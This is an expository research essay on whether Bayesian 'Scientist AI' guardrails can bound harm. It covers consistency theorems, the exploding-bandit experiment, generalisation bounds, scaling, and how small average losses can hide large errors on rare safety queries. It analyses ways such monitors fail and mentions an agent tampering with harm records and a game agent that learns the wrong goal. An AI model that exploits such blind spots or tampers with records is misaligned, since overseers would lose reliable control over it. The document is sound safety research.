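When there are many candidate theories, no general rate of convergence is possible. Luc Devroye's *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error for Finite Sample Size* (1982) shows that for any classification method and any number of examples, there is a problem on which the method still does little better than guessing, even though a perfect classifier exists. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs, each with a correct label fixed by a coin toss. After 10,000 examples, the learner has seen about 1 per cent of the inputs and can only guess the rest, so its error rate is about 0.495. It will eventually learn all the labels, but for any number of examples there is a larger problem of the same type on which its error rate would still be close to one half.

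Useful rates therefore require assumptions about the truth. A common one is smoothness. If the unknown function has d inputs and smoothness b, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, then the typical error of the best possible method is of order

n^(−b/(2b + d)).

The rate above comes from balancing the complexity of the class against the amount of data. Let N(ε) be the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε. Kleijn and van der Vaart explain that the best achievable error is roughly the ε at which log N(ε) = nε². For smooth functions, log N(ε) grows like ε^(−d/b), and solving for ε gives that rate.

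The rate slows quickly as the number of inputs, d, grows, because d is in the denominator of the exponent. With b = 2 and constants ignored, an error of 0.1 requires about 10^4 observations for d = 4 and 10^12 for d = 20. A description of a real situation may involve thousands of variables, which would require far more observations than any possible dataset could contain.

But these figures describe the hardest function in the class, and real problems usually have more structure. If only four of twenty inputs matter, a method that discovers which four needs closer to 10^4 examples than 10^12. The same applies if the data lie close to a four-dimensional surface in the input space, as images of an object do when only its position and the lighting vary. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (2020), Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that when the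 function is composed of simpler functions of a few variables each, suitable networks can converge at a rate that depends mainly on the hardest of these components, not on the total number of inputs. His result assumes that training finds a network with close to the lowest possible training error.

The success of large networks on language and images suggests that such structure is common, so the worst-case rates don't show that learning is hopeless. But questions about unprecedented dangers may not share the structure that made learning easy in those domains.

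### Bounding harm without knowing the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025) uses consistency results to design a guardrail. It describes a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, a vote may approve a harmful action. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some members may hold absurd theories. Under the paper's rules, pessimistic theories therefore count only if they are also plausible.

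The first rule assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution and a countable class of distinct theories, including the true one, τ*, with positive prior probability. By Doob's theorem, the posterior probability of τ* then goes to 1, so after some number of observations N it remains the most probable theory. For a proposed action, let h(τ) be the probability of harm according to theory τ. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ that maximizes P_n(τ)h(τ). From N onwards,

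P_n(τ*)h(τ̃) ≥ P_n(τ̃)h(τ̃) ≥ P_n(τ*)h(τ*).

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior probability, and the second because τ̃ maximizes the product. Dividing by P_n(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the risk under the cautious theory is always at least the true risk.

Before N, the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has posterior probability 0.1 and gives a risk of 0.5, while a false theory has posterior probability 0.9 and gives a risk of 0.06. The guardrail uses the theory with the larger product of probability and risk. The product is 0.05 for the true theory and 0.054 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory and estimates a risk of 0.06. The theorem gives no value for N, and we can't tell from the data when N has been passed.

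The second rule does not require independent data, so it also covers an agent whose earlier actions influence what it observes. It relies on a different martingale argument. After two failures, the posterior probability that the valve is defective is 0.8, and the inverse of that probability is 1.25. If the valve is in fact defective, the next test fails with probability 0.6, which lowers the inverse to 1.04, and passes with probability 0.4, which raises it to 1.56. The average is still 1.25. In general, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never increases on average, and an inequality due to Jean Ville limits the chance that it ever becomes very large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ times its prior probability.

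The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and shortlists each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times. The highest risk estimate from the shortlisted theories is then always at least the true risk.

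This bound holds for any amount of data, which makes it more useful than a limit theorem, but it can require an extremely small α. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and its prior probability is 2^(−1000), a guarantee with δ = 0.01 requires α to be below about 10^(−303). The guardrail would then have to act on any theory whose posterior probability reached that level, and among so many theories at least one would probably predict disaster from almost any action. A network also could not find all these theories by sampling. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the shortlist is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and they list excessive caution as an open problem.

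### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game where they could calculate the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten random bits. An action's average reward is the number of positions where both it and a hidden ten-bit string have a 1, and each reward includes random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden strings as equally likely and learns from the rewards. It favours actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best action. The game imitates situations in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

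Each game lasted at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games per setting. The guardrails rejected actions with an estimated risk above a cut-off C.

| Guardrail | Source of the risk estimate | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | The true theory | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | All theories, weighted by posterior | No explosions at low C, frequent at higher C, usually less reward than cheating |
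| First rule | The theory that maximizes posterior times risk | Very cautious |
| Second rule, α near 0 | The most pessimistic theory on a long shortlist | Rejects almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
| Second rule, α near 1 | The most pessimistic theory on a short shortlist | Rarely rejects anything, frequent explosions |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at C = 0.1, because a 0.1 risk of explosion per action gives a probability of 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93, of an explosion within 25 actions.

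At intermediate values of α, the second rule performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theorem guarantees little in that range, because with 1,024 equally probable theories it ensures a 95 per cent chance of never understating the risk only if α is below about 0.00005. In practice, at larger values of α, the rule overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

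The experiment shows that the rules behave as the theory predicts, and that caution has major drawbacks even in a small world. It does not test an approximate posterior. A co-author who introduced Bengio's blog post to an online forum expected readers to object that the hard part was obtaining the Bayesian oracle, and agreed.

### Does the guarantee assume what it should prove?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* states that its bounds depend on the true theory having positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as machine-written, objects that checking whether the class of theories includes an adequate description of the world is as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. It also claims that there is "no approximately-correct fallback" if the condition fails.

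The charge of circularity goes too far. If the world is computable, a prior over all computable theories would include the true one without anyone having to identify it first. Requiring the class to be countable is also a mild restriction if a computer has to represent the theories. But the true theory's prior probability would be tiny, which makes the bound nearly useless, and the posterior would be hard to compute.

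Bengio and colleagues remark that if the prior excludes the truth, the posterior should concentrate on the set of theories closest to it. Some of the guarantee would then survive, but the harm bound would limit the risk according to those theories, not the actual risk. The posterior also need not settle on one of them. In an example from the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, with chances of heads of p and 1 − p. The odds between them follow a random walk. With p = 0.6, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100 after 10,000 tosses, so the posterior will favour one false theory by more than 10^17 to 1. It will later favour the other just as strongly, and will keep switching forever.

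Bengio and colleagues hope that working with partial explanations will avoid the need for one theory that is right about everything. They also point out that data about harm are records of harm. The theory that an event is harmful and the theory that someone will record it as harmful make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. If the recording ever fails, the data favour the wrong theory. The second rule offers some protection, because with a small enough α both theories probably stay on the shortlist until the first failure. A guardrail that counts tampering with the records as harm could then block the first attempt.

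### Bounds for trained networks of finite size

Another branch of learning theory asks neither for a correct theory nor for unlimited data. Its bounds apply to the network that developers actually have. Suppose that they train on n independent examples and measure a loss between 0 and 1. For a single network chosen in advance, the probability that its average loss on the examples understates its average loss on new ones by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Developers choose the network after seeing the data, however, so the bound must cover every network they might have chosen. A compression bound does this by giving a network that takes K bits to describe a share 2^(−K) of the total permitted failure probability δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ2^(−K) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

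average loss on new examples ≤ average training loss + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 100 million examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.059 for a network that compresses to a million bits and 0.19 for one that compresses to ten million. For an uncompressed network with a billion 16-bit parameters, it is 7.4, which makes the bound useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") generalise this to a random choice of network. The developers fix a distribution π over networks before seeing the data and pick a distribution ρ afterwards. The divergence of ρ from π, plus a small logarithmic term, replaces K ln 2. The "prior" π can be any distribution, and a bad choice loosens the bound without making it false, whereas a bad prior in Bayesian inference can make the posterior converge to the wrong answer.

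For years such bounds were useless for large networks. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained meaningful bounds for language models with up to 849 million parameters by training them in a highly compressible form (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023). They counted each document as one example because the words within a document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2024) used martingales to count individual tokens instead. This gave far more data points and extended the bounds to a model with 70 billion parameters.

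Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked whether the bounds tighten as models grow. They studied models whose size and training data increase together in the most compute-efficient proportion, which keeps the number of parameters per token constant. Their bound depends on that number, on how much the loss varies, and on how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored with fewer bits. The last two fall as models grow, so the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks too. This supports the claim that scale improves reliability, but only for average performance on text like the training text.

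The proof relies on the average because individual losses vary unpredictably, but the average of many is usually close to its expected value. A particular long query usually appears at most once in the training data, so there is nothing to average. The token-based bounds are even narrower. They average over the tokens that might have followed the contexts in the training data, so they do not cover new contexts. None of these bounds measures the distance between a network and the posterior P_n.

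If one query in 10,000 concerns serious harm, a network could have the maximum loss on every such query and add only 0.0001 to its average loss, far less than the margin of 0.059 in the example above.

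## How close trained networks come to a posterior, and whether more compute closes the gap smoothly

Researchers can directly measure how far a network is from a posterior when the prior is simple enough for another method to compute that posterior. But a single measurement is a poor guide to what more compute would achieve, because the remaining error has several sources with different remedies.

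### Where the residual error comes from

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, break the error down for prior-data fitted networks, which developers train on simulated datasets using the recipe of Müller and colleagues. Let θ be the weights that training delivers, θ_M the weights that best fit the M simulated datasets used in training, and θ* the best weights that the network's design allows. If R is the average loss, then

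R(θ) − R(posterior) = [R(θ) − R(θ_M)] + [R(θ_M) − R(θ*)] + [R(θ*) − R(posterior)].

The left-hand side is the excess loss. On the right, the first bracket is the part due to imperfect optimisation, the second is the part due to too few training queries, and the third is the part due to limited capacity.

More simulation reliably reduces the error from training on too few datasets. Theory predicts that this error falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues trained sets of four small networks on different numbers of datasets and compared their average test loss with that of a network trained on at least a million. Tenfold increases in M removed between 86 and 93 per cent of this error, close to the predicted 90. Only a larger or better-designed network can reduce the error from limited capacity. There is no guarantee that the error from imperfect optimisation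 will shrink, since training adjusts the weights in small steps and may settle on a poor solution however long it runs.

The literature also describes an amortisation gap, the accuracy lost because one set of weights has to handle every query. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured it in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) by optimising the approximate posterior separately for each data point and comparing the result with a shared network's output. Sharing often caused more error than the limited form of the approximation. This gap overlaps with the three brackets, so it should not be added to them. If a network is too small to tell apart two equally common queries with posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, it minimises its squared error by answering 0.4 to both. A network tuned to either query alone could answer it exactly, so the error comes from both limited capacity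 and sharing. For yes-or-no queries, where the output can be any probability, all of the residual error is an amortisation gap in this sense.

Developers can observe part of the residual error without knowing the posterior. They train several networks that differ only in their random seeds and simulated data, then measure how much averaging the answers reduces the loss. The networks' mean excess loss equals this reduction plus the excess loss of the averaged answer. Suppose that on the third valve test, where the posterior gives 0.5, one network answers 0.4 and another 0.7. Their mean excess loss is 0.054, and the averaged answer, 0.55, has an excess loss of 0.005, so averaging removes 0.049. Their disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong. If both networks answer 0.9, the excess loss is 0.51 and averaging removes none of it, so networks can agree and still have a large error.

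Hülskamp and colleagues measured the observable part of the gap, disagreement between trained networks, in two designs for tabular data, TabICLv2 and nanoTabPFN. Disagreement fell quickly up to about 10,000 training datasets and then levelled off. Beyond that point, the share of real-world test cases on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent for TabICLv2 and from 6.7 to 3.7 per cent for nanoTabPFN. Enlarging TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered the share from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. Some disagreement on real data arises because the data do not resemble the prior, but simulated data showed the same pattern. Even at the full size of 27.5 million parameters, averaging the answers of eight networks beat the average single network on all 51 real-world datasets tested.

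### Networks compared with a known posterior

Trained networks come closest to the exact posterior on very regular tasks. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on problems with exact posteriors. In one, a random rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 different outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input after seeing some of the pairs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and the posterior gives each a probability of 0.25. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, so the network cannot memorise them. In another, a hidden process moves randomly among five states and emits a symbol at each step, and the network has to use the symbols to track the probability of each state.

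Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared entropies. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is, and for five states it ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on the pairing task. One of nearly the same size came within 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also compared the full distributions and found small differences. For the hidden-state task, however, they report a divergence of 0.00011 and a total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, of 0.018. A standard inequality limits that distance to 0.0074 for such a small divergence, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong or use a different definition.

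Size alone did not determine accuracy. To compare designs, Agarwal and colleagues trained another transformer with about 2.7 million parameters on the hidden-state task. Its entropy error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the network they had optimised for the task. A smaller transformer trained on a curve-fitting task with three unknown coefficients had a divergence of 0.034 from the exact answer, far larger than on the two discrete tasks.

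Hülskamp and colleagues chose a harder test, partly because they were dissatisfied with the existing evidence. In the original experiments of Müller and colleagues, the sampling method used as the reference for one of the priors had performed worse than the network it was meant to check. The new test used tables with four features and yes-or-no labels generated by a small random neural network. For the reference, they ran 24 long Markov chains on each of 512 tasks. Adding chains beyond about twelve barely changed the result.

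The network's average loss was very close to the reference, and most of the remaining divergence came from a small share of inputs. But relative to the precision of the reference, the match got worse as the tables grew. The network's divergence from the reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain with 64 rows of data, and 5.5 times with 4,096 rows. At 4,096 rows, the network's answer lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of inputs. When training included fewer large tables, the two ratios rose to 3 and 11. More data make the posterior sharper, but the network's answers did not sharpen enough and stayed too close to the middle. For a harm estimate near zero, this error is at least in the cautious direction, because it raises the estimate.

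The same network was almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies. Calibration is a much weaker property than agreement with the posterior. In the valve example, 15 per cent of all valves fail any given test, so a network that always output 0.15, whatever the earlier results, would be perfectly calibrated, even though the posterior gives 0.5 after two failures.

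General-purpose language models have no stated prior, so there is no exact posterior to compare them with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested them for the martingale property behind Doob's theorem, which every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the observations is irrelevant. The average prediction stayed constant over short sequences of the models' own predictions, as the property requires, but drifted over longer ones. Violations appeared in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is evidence against the idea that skill at predicting text automatically makes a model Bayesian. It can't be used to predict how a Predictor would do, because these models are several generations old and nobody trained them to match a posterior over such data.

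### Outside the training range

A deployed Predictor will meet queries unlike those in its training. In the hidden-state task, Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 steps and tested on longer ones. They also tested a transformer with attention disabled in the top two layers and a plain network with no attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier parts of its input. The table gives the average entropy errors in bits.

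| Network | 20 steps (as in training) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| No attention at all | 0.41 | about 0.4 | 0.40 |

The full transformer's error grew almost 400-fold but remained small, which suggests that it had learned a procedure it could repeat as many times as needed. The transformer without late attention also performed very well at 20 steps, but at 50 steps it was far worse than the plain network, which had never learned the task. A developer who tested only at the training length would have seen little sign of this failure.

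In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) offers a theoretical explanation for such failures, arguing that there is no reason to expect a network to behave like a posterior at dataset sizes it was not trained on. However, TabPFN, a network trained on simulated tables of up to about 1,000 rows, kept making better predictions as tables grew beyond that size, which seems to conflict with this argument.

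To explain this, Nagler separates error into variance, which changes from one random dataset to another, and bias, which remains after averaging over datasets. Attention takes a weighted average of the rows, so the influence of any single row, and with it the variance, shrinks as rows are added, whatever the network's weights. Bias disappears only if the network comes to rely on rows close to the query, but standard attention always gives some weight to distant ones. In simulations with five features, TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, while its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. Beyond that, more data made the predictions more stable but brought their average no closer to the truth, and a user could easily mistake this stability for convergence. Giving the network only the rows nearest to each query made the bias fall further.

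Networks also approximate the posterior less well on unusual inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3 without changing the rule that generated the labels, so the same posterior still gave the right answers. The gap between network and reference grew with each increase for all but the smallest tables. At 4,096 rows, it was larger than the gap between the reference and a predictor that knew the true rule, so poor approximation contributed more to the network's shortfall than limited data did. The mix of table sizes in training, which had mattered little for ordinary inputs, also mattered more.

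Other results are more encouraging. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues found that transformers often closely matched high-quality sampling methods on several standard statistical models, even when the test data differed from the training data. *Universal priors* (2026) studies transformers that estimate many related quantities at once. On inputs longer than those in training, their behaviour fitted a posterior that raises the likelihood to a power, much like the remedy Grünwald and van Ommen suggested for misspecified models. So behaviour outside the training range is sometimes orderly, but this depends on the task and the architecture, and the limit theorem does not guarantee it.

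### Smooth averages and uneven progress

The best evidence for smooth improvement comes from scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that average loss on text falls along a regular curve as networks, datasets and compute grow, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted the formula

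L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. The other two terms correspond to the excess loss. Halving both takes about 7.7 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 90-fold. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got exponents that imply about 50-fold.

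A guardrail depends on errors in probability, which shrink more slowly than the excess loss. When errors are small, the excess loss is proportional to their square, so halving a typical error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. With these exponents, that would take between about 2,400 and 8,300 times the compute. Nobody knows whether a Predictor would follow the same curve. Kang and colleagues constructed transformer weights whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so much faster progress is possible in principle for some problems.

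The curve also describes an average over all text, and particular abilities can improve much less evenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model has to get all five digits of an answer right, raising its accuracy per digit from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 raises its score from 0.03 to 0.17 and then to 0.59. The progress looks gradual under a score that gives partial credit.

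This reply is less reassuring for a guardrail, because a guardrail acts on an all-or-nothing threshold. If the Predictor's estimate of harm for a dangerous action rises steadily during training, from 0.001 to 0.005 to 0.05, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 allows the action at the first two stages and blocks it at the third. Developers who recorded only its decisions would see no progress and then a sudden change. Also, not all jumps are due to scoring. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2022 that transformers abruptly acquire a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns early in training, and that this leaves a visible bump in the loss curve itself.

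Calibration can get worse with further training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after initial training, with an average discrepancy of 0.007. After further training to make it a better assistant, the discrepancy was 0.074. But this later stage had a different objective, which rewarded answers that people preferred. The comparison is a reason not to add such a stage to a Predictor, but it provides little evidence about what happens when developers continue training on a strictly proper loss.

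Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones, is a more direct challenge. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples and described eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one task, the model is told to write a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends with a different, specified word. Larger models have memorized the quotation better, so they are more likely to complete it in the usual way despite the instruction. Their average loss on text is still lower, because most sentences that begin like a famous quotation do end like one.

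Some of these trends later reversed. Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest, and found that performance on six of them fell with size at first and then recovered. Such a curve is compatible with convergence to the right answer, and arises naturally when a network learns a common pattern before it learns the exceptions. An untrained Predictor might give a dangerous action a 0.5 probability of harm because it has learned nothing yet. It might give 0.005 after learning that actions of this kind are usually safe, and 0.9 only much later, after learning what makes this one different. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would stop the action at the beginning and end of training but allow it in between.

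Longer reasoning at the time of use also uses more compute, and it does not always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models such as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one task, models predicted students' grades from records of their habits. With short reasoning, they relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With longer reasoning, some gave more weight to features such as sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. The researchers had searched for tasks with this property, so the results do not mean that longer reasoning usually hurts. But they are relevant to Scientist AI, which would also generate intermediate statements to refine its answers. Extra steps can introduce plausible but irrelevant considerations,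 and a Predictor would have to learn to give them little weight.

### Whether a closer match to the posterior is safer

Approximating the posterior more closely makes the system safer only if the posterior itself behaves well on the queries that matter, and researchers have found cases where it does not.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues studied posteriors over neural network weights. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability, whereas ordinary training settles on one set. Practical methods approximate this average crudely. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised chips to approximate it much more closely. The resulting average beat a single network trained in the usual way on ordinary test images, but could do worse on images corrupted by noise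 and similar defects.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues) provided the explanation later the same year. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The weights attached to them have no effect on the fit, so the data don't constrain them, and they remain as random under the posterior as under the prior. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these unused weights to zero. If noise then brightens the corners, it doesn't affect the ordinarily trained network's output through these weights, but it changes the output of each network in the Bayesian average in a different, random way.

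Suppose the prior gives each weight in a one-layer network a standard deviation of 1, and noise sets 100 corner pixels to 0.5. This adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to the log-odds. Averaging over the weights then lowers a probability of 0.98 (log-odds of 4) to about 0.77. Here the prediction only becomes less confident, but in deeper networks the noise can also change which label is most probable. The problem is that the prior treats corner pixels as likely to matter, and Bayes' rule correctly applies that assumption. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that shrink the weights for features that do not vary in the training data, which made the networks more robust to many kinds of corruption.

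Later work on tables is consistent with this. Hülskamp and colleagues compared ways of averaging over the weights of prior-data fitted networks. Averaging several independently trained networks raised the log-probability of correct labels by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent on tables within the range of sizes used in training, and by 1.8 to 2.8 per cent on larger ones. A method that approximates the posterior around one trained solution gained 0.2 to 2.5 per cent within the training range. On larger tables, drawing more samples from the approximation did not reliably improve on using its centre alone.

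These findings apply only indirectly to Scientist AI, because in the 2025 plan one network generates theories about the world, and the prior is over those theories, not over network weights. In both cases, the posterior depends on the prior wherever the data are uninformative.

In another experiment, a network did better on new tasks by departing from the posterior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on linear regression problems drawn from a fixed list. The exact posterior gives weight only to problems on that list. With up to about 64 problems, the transformer closely matched the posterior and could not solve new ones. Above a threshold, which was roughly 2,900 problems for a small version of the network, the transformer departed from the posterior and could solve problems that were not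 on the list. Training four times as long produced similar learning curves, so the extra compute did not return the network to the posterior. If it had, the network would have lost its ability to solve new problems. A prior that covered every such problem would remove this conflict between matching the posterior and solving new problems, and a prior over all computable theories is meant to provide that coverage.

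Wide coverage doesn't determine how the prior divides its probability among theories that fit the data equally well. Supporters of the Bayesian approach point out that ordinary networks often learn accidental patterns. In a well-known example, developers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A posterior should give some probability to both explanations of the reward, collecting the coin and reaching the end. Critics of Bengio's agenda reply that this depends on the prior. If the prior favours the same simple patterns as ordinary training does, most of the posterior's weight will fall on theories with the same mistake, and the result will be little better than averaging several ordinary networks.

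The prior proposed for Scientist AI halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose that in all records of a chemical plant, high pressure and a red warning light occurred together, and that accidents happened only then. One theory predicts accidents from the pressure, and the other from the light. If the theory about the light is ten bits shorter, its prior probability is 1,024 times as high, and so is its posterior probability, because both theories fit the records equally well. If the light then fails while the pressure is high, and each theory's predictions are otherwise certain, the exact posterior puts the probability of an accident at about 0.001. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would let the operation continue. A network that gave both theories equal weight would output 0.5, and the guardrail would stop the operation. Training that brought this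 network closer to the posterior would make it less safe on this query.

Defenders of the approach concede that Bayesian methods may not solve this problem in practice, but see possible advantages over averaging ordinary networks. An explicit prior might be easier to inspect and change, and a Bayesian learner might represent many rival theories with far fewer resources. Better data would help more directly. A single record of an accident at high pressure with the light off would rule out the theory about the light, which no amount of further training on the existing records would do.

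## Why a small average error can hide large errors on rare questions

A network trained to match a posterior may be wrong about a danger even when the posterior is correct. The loss that training reduces is an average over many queries, as are most measurements of how closely a network follows a posterior. A guardrail matters mainly on the few queries about serious harm, and errors on those queries barely affect the averages.

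### How much error an average allows

Suppose that a set of queries S makes up a fraction p of all queries. Let e be the network's average excess loss over all queries, e_S its average inside the set, and e_R its average on the rest. Then

e = p e_S + (1 − p) e_R.

Under a strictly proper loss, no answer has a lower expected loss than the posterior's, so the excess loss on a query is never negative. The last term is therefore at least zero, which gives

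e_S ≤ e/p.

The two sides are equal when the network matches the posterior everywhere outside S. If S contains one query in 100,000, the average excess loss inside S can be 100,000 times the overall average.

Let S be the high-stakes queries, and suppose that on each of them the posterior probability of harm is 0.3 and the Predictor answers 0.001. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, the excess loss on each query is

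0.3 log(0.3/0.001) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.999) ≈ 1.711 − 0.249 ≈ 1.46 nats.

That penalty is about twice the loss from answering 0.5 to a yes-or-no question, but it raises the average over all queries by only 0.0000146 nats. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 still lets every one of these actions through. The transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained on curve fitting had an average divergence from the exact answer of 0.034, more than a thousand times the increase in the average here.

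Overlooking a smaller risk adds even less to the loss. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.02, an answer of 0.001 has an excess loss of 0.041 nats, although the guardrail should have stopped that action too.

Developers would struggle to notice such a small rise in the average loss. The loss they measure is the lowest achievable loss plus the excess, and they usually know only the sum. A measured loss of 0.3500146 nats could come from a Predictor with this fault on queries where the posterior itself would have a loss of 0.35 nats, or from a faultless Predictor on very slightly harder queries. Sampling noise can also hide the rise. If the loss varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, developers would need about five billion test queries to reduce two standard errors of the average to 0.0000146 nats.

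If developers had the posterior's answers, they could compare the two losses on each query. The losses would differ only on the high-stakes queries, and about two million test queries would expose the fault. But if developers could compute the posterior's answers, they would have little need for the network.

Bengio and colleagues require an objective with a known minimum of zero, but its value would not show which queries account for the remaining error. A value of 0.01 can come from slight errors on every query, or from slightly smaller ones plus a disastrous error on one query in 100,000.

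The bound e/p is a worst case. If errors were unrelated to the stakes of a query, the average excess loss inside S would be about e, the same as elsewhere. A small average error therefore doesn't rule out disaster, but the bound doesn't show that disaster is likely. The likelihood depends on whether errors tend to concentrate on high-stakes queries and whether developers can shift them elsewhere.

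### Giving safety queries more weight

The 2026 paper has a partial remedy. Under Requirement 5.17, the objective is an average of per-query losses,

J(Q) = E[J_(x,y)(Q)], with (x, y) drawn from a training distribution π,

and π must give the safety queries a total weight of at least τ_s, a positive number that the designers choose. Safety queries are the questions about harm that the guardrail asks. They include every query for which releasing an answer, instead of withholding it, could change the probability of the harmful event.

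Suppose the designers set τ_s to 1 per cent, so safety queries are a thousand times as common in training as in the example above. The same failure then adds 0.0146 nats to the average loss, and the bound on the excess loss inside the safety set falls from 100,000e to 100e.

With a strictly proper loss, the posterior minimises the objective for any positive weights, so weighting queries differently makes no difference in the limit of unlimited capacity and compute. It helps in practice because training stops early and networks are finite. Suppose a network is too small to tell apart two queries with posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights and squared error, it answers 0.4 to both. If the riskier query, the one at 0.6, has nine times the weight of the other, the network answers 0.56 to both. This cuts the error on the riskier query from 0.2 to 0.04 but raises the error on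 the other from 0.2 to 0.36.

Even when the safety set has a weight of 1 per cent, the network must be very accurate. If the average excess loss over all queries is 0.01 nats, the bound allows an average of 1 nat on the safety set, which is enough for the Predictor to make the same mistake on 68 per cent of safety queries. To be sure that it makes the mistake on at most 1 per cent of them, developers need an overall average below 0.00015 nats.

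Developers can also test safety queries separately, which is more informative. Across 1,000 situations like the one in the example, all with known outcomes, the posterior predicts about 300 cases of harm and the Predictor about one, so the fault would be obvious. This test works well for hazards that developers can name and have records of.

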